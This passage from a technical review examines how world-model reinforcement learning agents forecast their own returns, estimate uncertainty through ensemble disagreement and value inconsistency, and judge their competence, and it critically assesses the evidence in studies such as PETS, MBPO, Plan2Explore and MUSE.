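A forecast from imagined rollouts has a better chance, because the current actor chooses the actions. If the actor now wanders without reaching the goal, it should also do so in the simulation. Nijjer's work on ranking rollouts shows how such a forecast can still go wrong. In long tasks, one scoring method consistently ranked aimless rollouts above ones that reached the goal, because the critic's optimistic estimate at the end of an aimless rollout exceeded the reward for reaching the goal. In a short task with deadly lava, another method kept adding value after the imagined episode had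 ended, so 10 to 38% of the rollouts it selected for copying ended in the lava.

The solution was to prioritize rewards that the rollout reaches, stop counting when the imagined episode ends, and use the critic only to break ties between rollouts. This separated successful from unsuccessful rollouts perfectly, but the labels came from the same world model, not real episodes. The evidence that the reward head still works is similarly limited, because Nijjer tested it on posterior-informed latent states.

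The short rollouts are another obstacle. Some of these tasks take about 80 steps, so a 15-step rollout may earn nothing only because it stops too early, and adding the critic's estimate brings back the optimism that hid the problem. To expose the lost skill, the agent would have to simulate whole episodes with its current actor and without the critic. Nijjer didn't compare such forecasts with real returns, so we don't know whether the forecasts would have fallen when the agent lost the skill.

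## Estimating how far an imagined future can be trusted

Reward errors, TD errors and return gaps are available only after the agent has acted. Before it takes the first step, a robot at the top of a staircase needs some sign that its forecast is unreliable. It can look for disagreement between several learned models, or inconsistency among the value estimates of a single agent.

An agent can predict the next step, the whole trajectory or the return, and it may be right to trust one of these predictions and wrong to trust another. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor with its camera off, and its model overestimates every step by a centimetre. Each one-step prediction is good, but after 500 steps the robot is five metres short of where the model places it. By contrast, the path of a marble dropped into a bowl is hard to predict, but the marble will come to rest at the bottom, so a return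 that depends only on where it stops is easy to forecast.

### Disagreement between several models

In an ensemble, several networks learn the same prediction task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, they all have to fit the same observations and end up predicting much the same thing. Where data are lacking, nothing in training makes them agree. The usual measure of disagreement is the variance of their predictions:

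$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the next state predicted by network $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all $K$ networks. Suppose five networks predict how far a ball will roll. For a familiar push they predict 40, 41, 39, 40 and 40 cm, a variance of 0.5. For an unfamiliar push they predict 40, 55, 28, 46 and 31 cm, a variance of 121.5. The average is 40 cm both times, so the agent can tell only from the variance that the second prediction is less reliable.

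*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea in an agent called PETS, which predicts physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Each of its five networks learns from its own random resample of the data and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty. A single network's variance can't represent both because, as Chua and colleagues point out, it takes arbitrary values for inputs outside the training data.

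PETS extends this to whole trajectories. It starts 20 simulated trajectories from the current state and, in one version, assigns each to a single network for the entire rollout. The variance of any predicted quantity $x$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid b)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathrm{E}[x\mid b]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

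where $b$ is the network. Chua and colleagues apply the split to states, but it works equally well for returns. If one network produces returns of 9 and 11 and another produces 3 and 5, the variance within each network is 1, and the variance between their averages of 10 and 4 is 9. Most of the doubt about the return is then epistemic, and more data could remove it. The split requires each trajectory to stay with one network. If the agent draws a new network at every step, the networks' differences get mixed into every trajectory.

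PETS learned to control a simulated cheetah with about an eighth of the experience that a leading model-free method needed. However, the planner only averaged predicted rewards over the 20 trajectories, and the experiments measured rewards without testing whether disagreement predicted the model's errors. A single network with a variance output did better than an ensemble without one, so much of the gain came from modelling the noise.

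### Choosing how many steps to imagine

A simpler precaution is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, presented MBPO, which also has an ensemble but draws a random member at each step and doesn't measure disagreement. It starts its rollouts from states recorded in the real environment and stops them after $k$ steps. Janner and colleagues prove that the true return $\eta$ can't fall below the return of these branched rollouts by more than a penalty:

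$$\eta_{\text{branch}}-\eta\;\le\;\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(k\,\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\Big)$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error per step under the current policy. Longer rollouts shrink the $\epsilon_\pi$ term, because they rely less on the old policy, but the $\epsilon_m$ term grows with every imagined step.

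With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, a model error of 5% makes the penalty smallest for rollouts of about 70 steps. At 10% error, no rollout length reduces the penalty. Like the simulation lemma, the formula is too loose to use as an error bar, because even the smallest penalty at 5% error is about 1,690 times the largest reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward.

A fixed rollout length also treats familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a later extension of MBPO that uses the model's uncertainty to decide how far to roll out. In another variant, M2AC, described in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent ranks imagined samples at each step by how much one network's prediction differs from those of the others, and keeps only the least uncertain share. Longer rollouts could improve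 M2AC's performance, whereas they made MBPO's drop rapidly. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) lists MOPO, a 2020 method that learns from a fixed dataset, among the methods that use epistemic uncertainty to keep a policy from exploiting its model's errors.

### From physical states to latent states

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) moves the ensemble into latent space. Measuring disagreement between predicted images would take a lot of computation, and much of the disagreement would concern details that don't matter. The paper's agent, Plan2Explore, has one RSSM world model and an ensemble of five small additional networks. Each network takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the image encoder's features at the next step. The variance formula is unchanged.

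Plan2Explore uses disagreement as a reward for exploration. An earlier method, *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), computed this reward only for states the agent had already reached. Plan2Explore also computes it for imagined states, so the agent can plan a route to places it has never seen. Once the agent has collected data there, the networks' predictions converge and the reward disappears. This happens even where outcomes are random, because all five networks learn the same average outcome. The agent therefore avoids getting stuck on noise, a problem Schmidhuber identified in 1991.

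Sekar and colleagues justify the measure with information theory. The information that the next features $h$ would provide about the correct model parameters $w$ is

$$I(h;w\mid s,a)=H(h\mid s,a)-H(h\mid w,s,a)$$

This subtracts aleatoric from total uncertainty, as Acharya and colleagues did for Pusher, with each measured as an entropy $H$. Plan2Explore's small networks assume a fixed amount of noise, so the aleatoric entropy is constant. The agent then only has to maximize the total entropy, and it uses the variance between the networks' predictions as a substitute.

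*InDRiVE* (2025) adapts the method to DreamerV3 for simulated driving. Its networks predict the discrete code, which has 32 variables with 32 classes each, and the disagreement is the variance between their predictions, averaged over those 1,024 numbers. Training the ensemble doesn't change the world model, so the agent can't reduce disagreement by making its latent states easier to predict.

After exploring without any task reward, Plan2Explore learned control tasks almost as well as an agent that had received rewards throughout. This is good evidence that high disagreement identifies places worth exploring. Self-monitoring, however, requires that predictions be trustworthy when disagreement is low. Overlooking some of the model's errors only slows an explorer's learning, but a robot that relies on those predictions to act safely may fall.

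### Inconsistency among an agent's own values

An agent with one world model and one critic can look for a warning without training anything else. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compute the value of the same state several times, each time unrolling the model further before consulting the critic:

$$\hat v^{k}(s_0)=\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\,\hat r_{i+1}+\gamma^{k}v(\hat s_k)\right]$$

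With $k=0$, this is the critic's estimate for the current state. With $k=3$, it is three predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate for the state after them. If the model and critic are both correct, every $k$ gives the same value. Filos and colleagues use the standard deviation of these values to measure uncertainty.

The following example leaves out discounting. The model predicts rewards of 1, 1 and 0 in both situations.

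| Steps unrolled | Rewards so far | Critic afterwards, situation A | Value, A | Critic afterwards, situation B | Value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The four values have a standard deviation of 0.07 in situation A and 1.55 in situation B. An agent that used only its critic would forecast a return of 5 in both. In B, the four estimates can't all be right, so the model, the critic or both must be wrong.

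Each difference between neighbouring values is a TD error computed from an imagined reward and next state. In B these errors are −1.2, +2.6 and −4.2. The agent can therefore run the TD check before it acts, but only against its own model.

Filos and colleagues tested the measure with Muesli, an agent whose model predicts expected rewards and values, on five video games from the Procgen suite. They trained it on different numbers of levels and measured inconsistency over five steps. Inconsistency was always low on training levels and higher on unseen ones. With more training levels, inconsistency on the unseen levels fell and performance there improved. An explicit ensemble of five critics behaved similarly. However, the researchers had added fixed random networks to Muesli's value and reward heads to make the estimates more diverse in unvisited states, so the signal didn't come entirely from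 ordinary training.

They also used inconsistency to guide Dreamer's exploration in a walking task with its smaller rewards removed. A planner that used only the average of the values scored 690, and one that also sought out inconsistency scored 1,000. With more of the rewards removed, the scores were 210 and 330. That difference is within the spread expected from three runs.

Unlike latent disagreement, value inconsistency does not respond to changes that don't affect reward, such as a repainted wall, which is an advantage when forecasting a return.

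Low inconsistency is weak evidence that a forecast is right, especially in Dreamer. Filos and colleagues note that Dreamer's critic learns only from the model's rollouts, so its values come to match the model's predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 behind a door. A critic trained in that model will also assign a value of 10 to the spot in front of the door. Unrolling the model for one, two or three steps will then always give 10, so the spread is zero even though the forecast is wrong. DreamerV3 reduces this risk by training its critic partly on recorded rewards, but this helps only in situations the recordings cover.

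Chance can also create inconsistency without any error. If a predicted reward depends on a coin toss, the values along one sampled rollout will differ even if the model and critic are perfect, so the agent has to average each $\hat v^k$ over many rollouts before comparing them. Muesli's model avoids most of this problem because it predicts averages directly.

### Imagined rollouts that drift towards the familiar

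Berger and colleagues examined whether latent disagreement tracks the error of long rollouts. They trained simulated agents to swing up a pole on a cart and to control a running cheetah, a hopping robot and a running two-legged walker. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, each with a different random seed. They tested two versions of the RSSM, one with continuous codes and one with discrete codes like DreamerV3's, though without DreamerV3's other changes.

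The researchers used five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured disagreement as a divergence between the networks' predicted distributions. For each trained agent, they collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states. The agent repeats each action twice, so 50 steps correspond to 100 simulator steps, or a tenth of a standard episode in these tasks. From these rollouts, the researchers selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts.

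To measure the true error, the researchers trained a decoder that reads body positions out of the latent state. The agent then imagined 50 steps without new observations, choosing its actions from the imagined states. The researchers executed the same actions in the simulator from the same starting state and compared the predicted body positions with the actual ones.

The prediction error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but the ensemble's disagreement didn't. Disagreement stayed low and stable from familiar starts, and it began high from unfamiliar ones but quickly fell to the same level, even as the predicted body moved further from the real one. An agent that checked disagreement only late in a rollout from an unfamiliar start would therefore have missed the error.

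Posterior-informed rollouts stayed accurate from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts their error fell as new observations came in. They used the same decoder as the other rollouts, so a poor decoder can't explain why the error of those rollouts grew.

Berger and colleagues attribute the result to attractor behaviour, the RSSM's tendency to pull rollouts towards regions of latent space that its training covered well. Suppose the cheetah starts on its back, a position it has rarely experienced. After a few imagined steps, the latent state may represent a cheetah running normally. All five networks were trained on thousands of examples of what follows a normal stride, so their predictions agree, even though the real cheetah is still on its back. The ensemble measures how well the agent knows what follows from the imagined state, so it cannot detect that the imagined state is wrong.

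The evidence for the drift itself comes from plots. For each task, the researchers took the best training run, projected its latent states onto two dimensions and drew the typical direction of movement in each region. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts came to follow these typical movements. For comparison, the researchers plotted rollouts from an ensemble that predicted a similar cheetah's physical state, and those from unfamiliar starts became unstable instead. A two-dimensional projection can hide differences between states, and the researchers call these results observations rather than definitive findings.

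The selection of starting states also exaggerates part of the effect. States chosen for extremely high disagreement will usually be followed by states with less, even without an attractor. The familiar starts began with the lowest disagreement, so selection alone would make it rise afterwards, but it stayed low while the error grew. They are therefore the stronger evidence that disagreement does not reflect accumulated error.

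Low disagreement along those rollouts may even be accurate for single steps. In the corridor example, an ensemble's low disagreement would correctly indicate that each step is predictable to within a centimetre. Berger and colleagues' networks predict one step ahead, so the experiment can't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones that all five networks share.

### Why the imagined rewards were too high

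In the same study, the researchers compared predicted rewards with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, using 5,000 rollouts per setting from random starts. The predictions were accurate when the model received observations at every step, but without them it systematically overestimated the rewards. The forecast return would therefore exceed the actual return, even in the environment where the agent was trained. The paper shows the size of the overestimate only in plots.

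One possible explanation is drift. A trained cheetah spends most of its time running fast, so the familiar region also has high rewards. An imagined rollout that drifts there will collect rewards that the cheetah doesn't earn in the actual environment.

But the policy also learned inside this model and may exploit its errors, which would produce the same overestimate without any drift. Janner and colleagues describe such exploitation as a general danger of training in imagination. Berger and colleagues measured rewards only with the agent's own policy, and claim only that the drift may contribute to the overestimate. Replaying a fixed set of actions that were not optimized in the model would help separate the two causes.

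The choice of tasks may also favour optimism, since all four reward the agent at almost every step for moving well. In Minecraft, the agent rarely finds diamonds, so the familiar region contains none. If the model's predictions drift towards that region, they could miss a reward the agent is about to get, and the forecast would be too low. Nobody has tested this in the study's setting, so the general risk is a forecast biased towards the agent's usual results.

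### Filtering rollouts by disagreement

Other researchers have used latent disagreement successfully. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds five small networks to DreamerV3, each of which predicts the encoder's features at the next step, as in Plan2Explore. The disagreement among their predictions serves as a bonus reward for exploration and as a filter for imagined rollouts.

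The filter works as follows.

1. For each depth of the rollout, the agent keeps a running average of disagreement and its standard deviation.
2. It flags an imagined state whose disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth.
3. If at least a quarter of a rollout's states are flagged, the agent discards the whole rollout before training the actor and critic. With DreamerV3's usual 15 steps, that means four flagged states.

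In a simulated motorway task, the agent earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best other agent. It drove further than DreamerV3 (502 metres against 391), but its crashes were more severe. On six robot-control tasks, it averaged 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. Liu and colleagues picked tasks on which DreamerV3 struggles when given images, so the average gain may be smaller on other tasks.

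The bonus could explain these gains without the filter, but the filter alone also beat DreamerV3 on the motorway task. This suggests that the discarded rollouts were worse than average for training. Liu and colleagues didn't compare disagreement with the model's true error, so their results show that the signal is useful but not how accurate it is.

The filter can also work with a much less informative signal than a forecast can, because it only compares each rollout with others of the same depth. If every rollout is badly wrong by step 12 and the networks disagree about all of them equally, the filter flags none. Removing the worst rollouts can still improve training, but an agent deciding whether to attempt a staircase needs to judge its rollouts against an absolute standard.

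### Short horizons, long horizons and different policies

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from this difference in purpose. Horizon matters too, since DreamerV3's rollouts end after 15 steps, while Berger and colleagues ran theirs for 50. Disagreement was high at the start of their unfamiliar rollouts, so a filter could catch some of those rollouts before the drift hides them.

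The horizon doesn't fully explain the results, though. Liu and colleagues found that disagreement rose with depth on all four of their benchmarks, but Berger and colleagues found no comparable rise over the same first 15 steps of their 50-step rollouts. The policies may account for this difference. Liu and colleagues' agent receives a bonus for reaching states where its networks disagree, so its imagined rollouts should head towards such states. Berger and colleagues tested policies trained only for the task, which favour familiar, rewarding behaviour. The two studies also predict different targets, measure disagreement differently and use mostly different tasks. Measuring disagreement and true error in one agent, with and without the exploration bonus, could settle whether the policy is responsible.

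Until then, an agent should trust low disagreement less the longer it has imagined without an observation, and take high disagreement seriously at any depth. It can also track the highest disagreement so far in a rollout. This would preserve the early warning in rollouts from unfamiliar starts, where disagreement was high at first and then fell. Liu and colleagues' filter similarly retains early warnings because it counts flagged states over the whole rollout. Remembering earlier disagreement wouldn't help with familiar starts, where it was low throughout.

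### From doubtful steps to a doubtful return

Adding up doubt along a rollout has a basis in theory. The formula for the return gap sums the model's one-step errors over the states the agent really visits, which the agent doesn't know in advance. The same derivation with the real and imagined environments exchanged gives

$$\hat J-J=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathrm{E}_{\text{imagined}}\Big[\hat r-r+\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P-P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

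where $V$ is the true expected return from a state. This version uses only imagined states, so an agent that knew its one-step errors there could work out exactly how far its forecast was off.

Disagreement is an imperfect substitute for those errors because it can be low where the error is large. It also does not account for $V$, so a harmless mistake about the colour of a wall counts as much as a mistake about the edge of a staircase. In latent space, an imagined code may not correspond to any real state, and the formula then has no true transition to compare it with.

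Small errors in predicted states can also produce large errors in predicted returns. *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* (2019) found that on Pendulum, the error in estimated value could grow very quickly with the planning horizon even when the model's loss was small. A threshold on next-step disagreement would therefore have to change with the forecast's length.

A more direct approach is to train several complete world models, each with its own reward head and critic, run the policy in each and compare the returns. Plan2Explore's small networks can't do this because they share a single world model and predict only its next features. Five models take roughly five times as much compute to train and run, but the spread of their returns is at least in the same units as the forecast.

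The five models can still share a bias. If they all learn from the same recordings of a cheetah that nearly always runs well, they may all predict that it gets back on its feet. Their predicted returns would then be similar, and all would be too high.

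## Recognising low competence

An agent's competence depends on its real results, so it can't judge its competence from its own confidence, even when all its models agree. Uncertainty and novelty are easier to compute than competence, but they can't substitute for it either.

### Competence against a standard

Israelsen and colleagues tie competence to the agent, the context in which it works, the outcomes that matter and a standard for those outcomes. If every attempt either meets the standard or misses it, competence in a situation $s$ is a probability:

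$$c_\pi(s)=P(\text{the outcome meets the standard}\mid s,\pi)$$

An agent with policy $\pi$ is competent in $s$ if this probability reaches a required level, such as 0.6. Both the standard and the level come from outside the agent. For a delivery vehicle, the standard could be a limit on delivery time, the share of damaged goods or the number of complaints from other drivers. If deliveries take between 8 and 12 minutes, the vehicle always meets a 15-minute limit and never a 5-minute one.

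Three other quantities are easy to mistake for competence:

| Quantity | What it describes | Example: a robot at the foot of a spiral staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The real chance of meeting the standard | It would reach the top in 30% of attempts |
| Confidence | The agent's estimate of that chance | It forecasts 80% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | How far the estimate may be off for lack of data | Its five models forecast between 35% and 98% |
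| Novelty | How unlike the training data the situation is | It trained only on straight stairs |

A single forecast of success doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success from its own record and starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Before the first attempt, its estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, its estimate is still 0.5, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05.

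The chance of success can also be low for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, no policy can fetch a cup from a kitchen without cups. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests language-model agents, separates what a task permits from what an agent can solve. In its baseline test on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent recognised the obstacle in 84.4% of cases, but in only 40.6% did it also act accordingly and respond properly when asked to reconsider.

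In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind taxonomy of cognitive abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing one's limitations from monitoring one's current performance. In a robot, a stored record of falls on stairs would be knowledge of a limitation, and lowering its estimate of success when a foot slips would be monitoring. They also note that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in this area.

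### Familiar failures and unfamiliar situations

Suppose a delivery robot has driven at the same steep concrete ramp 40 times and reached the top 4 times. Its world model has plenty of data on the ramp and has learned that the wheels slip. Most imagined rollouts end at the bottom, separately trained models agree, and the forecast chance of success is about 10%. To recognise its low competence, the agent only has to compare this forecast with the required 60%. Epistemic uncertainty is low here, so an agent that gave a warning only when its models disagreed would keep driving at the ramp.

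Suppose a robot reaches a ramp of wet metal, a surface it has never driven on. Its model learned from dry concrete and forecasts an 85% chance of success. The real chance could be 20%, or 95% if the metal has good grip. The agent therefore needs a separate signal that the forecast may be unreliable. That signal can disappear during a long imagined rollout if the rollout drifts towards familiar situations.

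The novelty of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a truck able to deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies too, because the cargo hardly changes the task. But a new instruction to save fuel or avoid potholes can make the task harder, even on roads the truck has driven many times, if its designers didn't allow for such instructions.

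| | The policy does well | The policy does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | Doughnuts on the usual route | The concrete ramp |
| Unfamiliar situation | Bread on the usual route | The metal ramp, if it is slippery |

A novelty detector used as a competence alarm would stop the truck with the bread and let the robot drive at the concrete ramp.

But familiarity with a task doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Nijjer's agent had practised SimpleCrossing, but its critic's estimates stayed high after the actor lost the skill. An agent can reliably forecast failure on a familiar task only if the forecast reflects its current policy.

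Unfamiliar situations also become familiar as the agent fails in them. If the agent that began with an estimated 0.5 chance of success fails five times in a row, its estimate falls to 0.14, even without a world model. Such failures can be harmful, so tests of self-monitoring need to separate warnings given before the first failure from those given after several.

### Five factors of self-confidence

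Even a careful forecast covers only part of what determines competence. The framework by Israelsen and colleagues, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has five factors, each with its own standard:

- **Alignment with the user's intent:** does the task as programmed match what the user wants?
- **Model and data validity:** do the model's predictions fit what the agent observes?
- **Solver quality:** is the method that produces the policy good enough for this task and model?
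- **Expected outcome assessment:** how do the predicted outcomes compare with the required ones?
- **Historical performance:** how did earlier attempts at this task or similar ones turn out?

An outcome forecast supplies only the expected outcome assessment, which can be calculated with a formula such as Generalized Outcome Assessment. The forecast assumes that the model and the reward function are correct. If a robot forecasts a 90% chance of arriving on time, it will still forecast 90% when the user cared about a quiet ride instead, or when the real floor has a patch of ice that the model lacks.

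A poor solver affects the forecast, but the forecast doesn't identify the cause. Israelsen and colleagues show this with the vehicle that has to evade a pursuer. In one case, the solver had not finished improving the policy, and every simulated return was negative. The outcome assessment was −1, the lowest possible score. That was correct for the policy in use, but an impossible road network could have produced the same score. More computing time might have fixed the unfinished policy, but it would not have helped with an impossible network.

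A separate measure of solver quality compares the agent's simulated returns with those of a trusted solver on the same task. The score ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the two are equally good. Running the trusted solver on every new task would take too long, so one neural network predicts its average return and another predicts the standard error. Both networks were trained on data from 341 randomly generated road networks.

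The solver in these tests simulates possible moves up to a fixed depth. On a road network with 13 intersections, depths of 6 to 10 all did about as well as the trusted solver, which searched 9 moves deep. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver searched 25 moves deep, and only 22 and 28 came close among the other depths tested. A vehicle set up for the small network would therefore perform poorly on the unfamiliar large one, even with an exact world model of both, because its search would be too shallow.

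More planning didn't always help either. On the large network, a depth of 1 scored 0.83, better than depths of 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers at intermediate depths planned far enough ahead to hesitate but not far enough to find a way past the pursuer, so they lost reward by loitering.

A good outcome assessment means little if solver quality is poor, but solver quality does not depend on the outcome assessment. Both are unreliable if the model is wrong. One cautious way to combine the factors is to report the lowest score, which the framework suggests but does not test. An agent with an outcome score of 0.9 and a model score of 0.2, on a common scale, would then report 0.2.

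Only outcome assessment and solver quality have detailed implementations so far. Model validity is harder to assess because the obvious method is to check how well the model fits recorded experience of the task. The vehicle has no such records before its first delivery on a new road network, which is when a wrong forecast is most likely. The agent also computes most of the factors from its own version of the task. Israelsen and colleagues accept that this leaves room for unjustified confidence, so they call for tests against real outcomes.

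There is some evidence that adding reports on solver quality to reports on expected outcomes is useful to people. In one study, 255 online participants approved or cancelled deliveries by a simulated vehicle. Those who received both reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

### Why ranking and calibration need separate tests

Suppose a robot forecasts a 0.9 chance of success in situation A and 0.7 in situation B, when the true chances are 0.6 and 0.2. The robot has ranked the situations correctly, but both forecasts are far too high.

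AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, doesn't reveal this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The Brier score does reveal it, because its expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{Brier}]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i(1-c_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-c_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast for attempt $i$ and $c_i$ is the true probability of success. The first sum comes from randomness in the outcomes, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second comes from errors in the forecasts.

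| Forecaster | Forecast in A (true chance 0.6) | Forecast in B (true chance 0.2) | AUROC | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Always the average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The overconfident robot has the same AUROC as the correct one, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. The robot that always forecasts its average success rate of 40% is calibrated, because it succeeds in 40% of its attempts. But it can't tell A from B, so it can't recognise where it is weak.

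Even the correct forecaster has an AUROC of only 0.71, because many of the outcomes depend on luck. A modest AUROC therefore doesn't prove poor self-assessment. With two equally common situations, a correct forecaster would reach 0.95 only if the true chances were about 95% and 5%. A very high AUROC shows both that the outcomes were nearly certain and that the forecaster could tell them apart.

Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated where it matters, such as in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success for each of 1,000 attempts, 900 in familiar situations and 100 in unfamiliar ones. It succeeds in 85% of the familiar attempts and 35% of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 765 + 35 = 800 successes. The overall success rate matches the forecast, so a calibration test on all the attempts together would not reveal the agent's overconfidence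 in unfamiliar situations. Researchers need to test those situations separately, with enough attempts to estimate the success rate, because a single attempt shows only success or failure.

A test also has to count unnecessary warnings, because an agent that declines every task recognises all its failures. *Agentic Self-Awareness* found a similar problem when searching for better instructions and tools to use with a fixed language model. Selecting them only for how well the agent declined impossible tasks could reduce its success on feasible ones.

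### The success head in MUSE

*Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) directly tests whether an agent with a learned world model can judge its competence on new tasks. Valiente and Pilly built one version of their agent on DreamerV3 and another on a language model. The figures below come from the paper's first version, published in November 2024.

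MUSE extends DreamerV3, which has reward and continue heads, with a head that predicts success. The new head has one output for each of five time bins and learns from the environment's signal that the agent has completed the task. Separate time bins can distinguish a certain success far in the future from an uncertain one in the near future, which the critic's discounted estimate cannot do.

The test used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The agent trained on ten tasks and then had 20 episodes to adapt to each of ten new ones. The comparison agent, DreamerV3, does not forecast success, so Valiente and Pilly used the values from its critic, counting those above the median as forecasts of success and those below it as forecasts of failure.

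| | MUSE | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of success forecasts | 92% | 39% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Novel tasks solved | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

### Acting on the forecast by changing the latent state

MUSE also uses the success head to choose its actions, which Valiente and Pilly call self-regulation. The agent calculates how its predicted success would change if the latent state were slightly different, and moves the latent state a small distance in the direction that raises the prediction. In outline, the update is

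$$z' = z+\beta\,\nabla_z\,\hat c_H(z)$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $\hat c_H$ is the predicted success over a horizon of $H=10$ steps, and the step size $\beta$ is 0.02. The policy then acts from the altered state. Suppose the prediction is 0.40 and the gradient has a length of 2. The update moves the latent state by 0.04 and raises the prediction by about $0.02\times 2^2=0.08$, to 0.48.

The update changes only the agent's latent state, and the arm has not yet moved. The update can still help, because the policy may choose an action that suits a more promising situation, and that action may bring the situation about. But if the success head wrongly associates some feature of the latent state with success, the gradient will point towards that feature, much as a policy trained in imagination learns to reach states where the model wrongly predicts rewards. The small step size limits how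 far such an error can shift the latent state.

The prediction of 0.48 is also no longer an independent estimate of the agent's chances, since the agent chose the altered state because its prediction was high. A forecast meant as a warning should come from the unaltered latent state or from a second network that doesn't help choose the action.

*Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) keeps the two functions separate. It adds a success forecast to robot models that predict future observations and actions together. Like the head in MUSE, the forecast is trained only on whether attempts succeeded or failed, but computing it doesn't change the predicted actions. The computation takes only 1.6 milliseconds for each group of actions.

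### How much the Meta-World result proves

The clearest result is that MUSE solved more tasks. Both agents attempted the same ten novel tasks, and MUSE did better on all seven where their results differed. If the agents were equally good, the probability of this would be 1 in 128. However, MUSE has both the success signal as additional training information and the self-regulation step, so the comparison does not separate their effects. A more informative baseline would be DreamerV3 with the success signal as an extra reward but without the self-regulation step on the latent state.

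The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. A cut at the median makes the critic forecast success for half of all steps, whatever the real success rate. If only 10% of steps belong to successes, a critic that ranks them perfectly is right on only 60% of all steps, because it labels 40% as successes when they belong to failures. A fair test would have used the success signal to choose the critic's threshold as well.

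AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so 0.95 against 0.63 is the better comparison. But the critic's AUROC of 0.63 is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 39%. If the median was taken over the scored steps, that accuracy allows an AUROC of at most 0.628, and only if half the steps belong to successes and the values are ordered in an extremely unusual way. More likely, the median came from other data, or the two figures were averages over different groups of steps.

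The baseline's AUROC is also hard to interpret, because an AUROC requires both successes and failures, and DreamerV3 solved none of the novel tasks. DreamerV3 may have succeeded in occasional episodes without meeting the criterion for a solved task, or Valiente and Pilly may have applied its critic to episodes in which MUSE was acting, but the paper does not make clear which. In the second case, a low score would be unsurprising, because the critic would have been evaluating a different policy from the one it was trained on.

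There are also far fewer independent observations than forecasts. Valiente and Pilly pooled forecasts from individual steps across the adaptation episodes, but all steps in an episode share the same outcome, so ten tasks with 20 episodes each give at most 200 independent observations. Episodes of the same task also resemble each other. If the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, the effective sample size is closer to ten.

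Pooling results across tasks also affects what the AUROC means. Suppose an agent always succeeds at seven tasks and always fails at three. A head that recognises only the task can give the seven a high forecast and the three a low one, and its AUROC will be a perfect 1, but it could not tell a good attempt from a bad one within a task. Calculating the AUROC separately for each task with both successes and failures would show whether the head can make that distinction.

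How the head came to recognise the tasks matters even more. It may have kept learning from the success signal during the 20 adaptation episodes, in which case some of its correct forecasts could simply reflect the failures it had just recorded. By the tenth failed attempt, the task is no longer unfamiliar, and even the simple success count would give a low forecast. Such rapid learning is useful, but it is different from recognising low competence when the agent first encounters a task.

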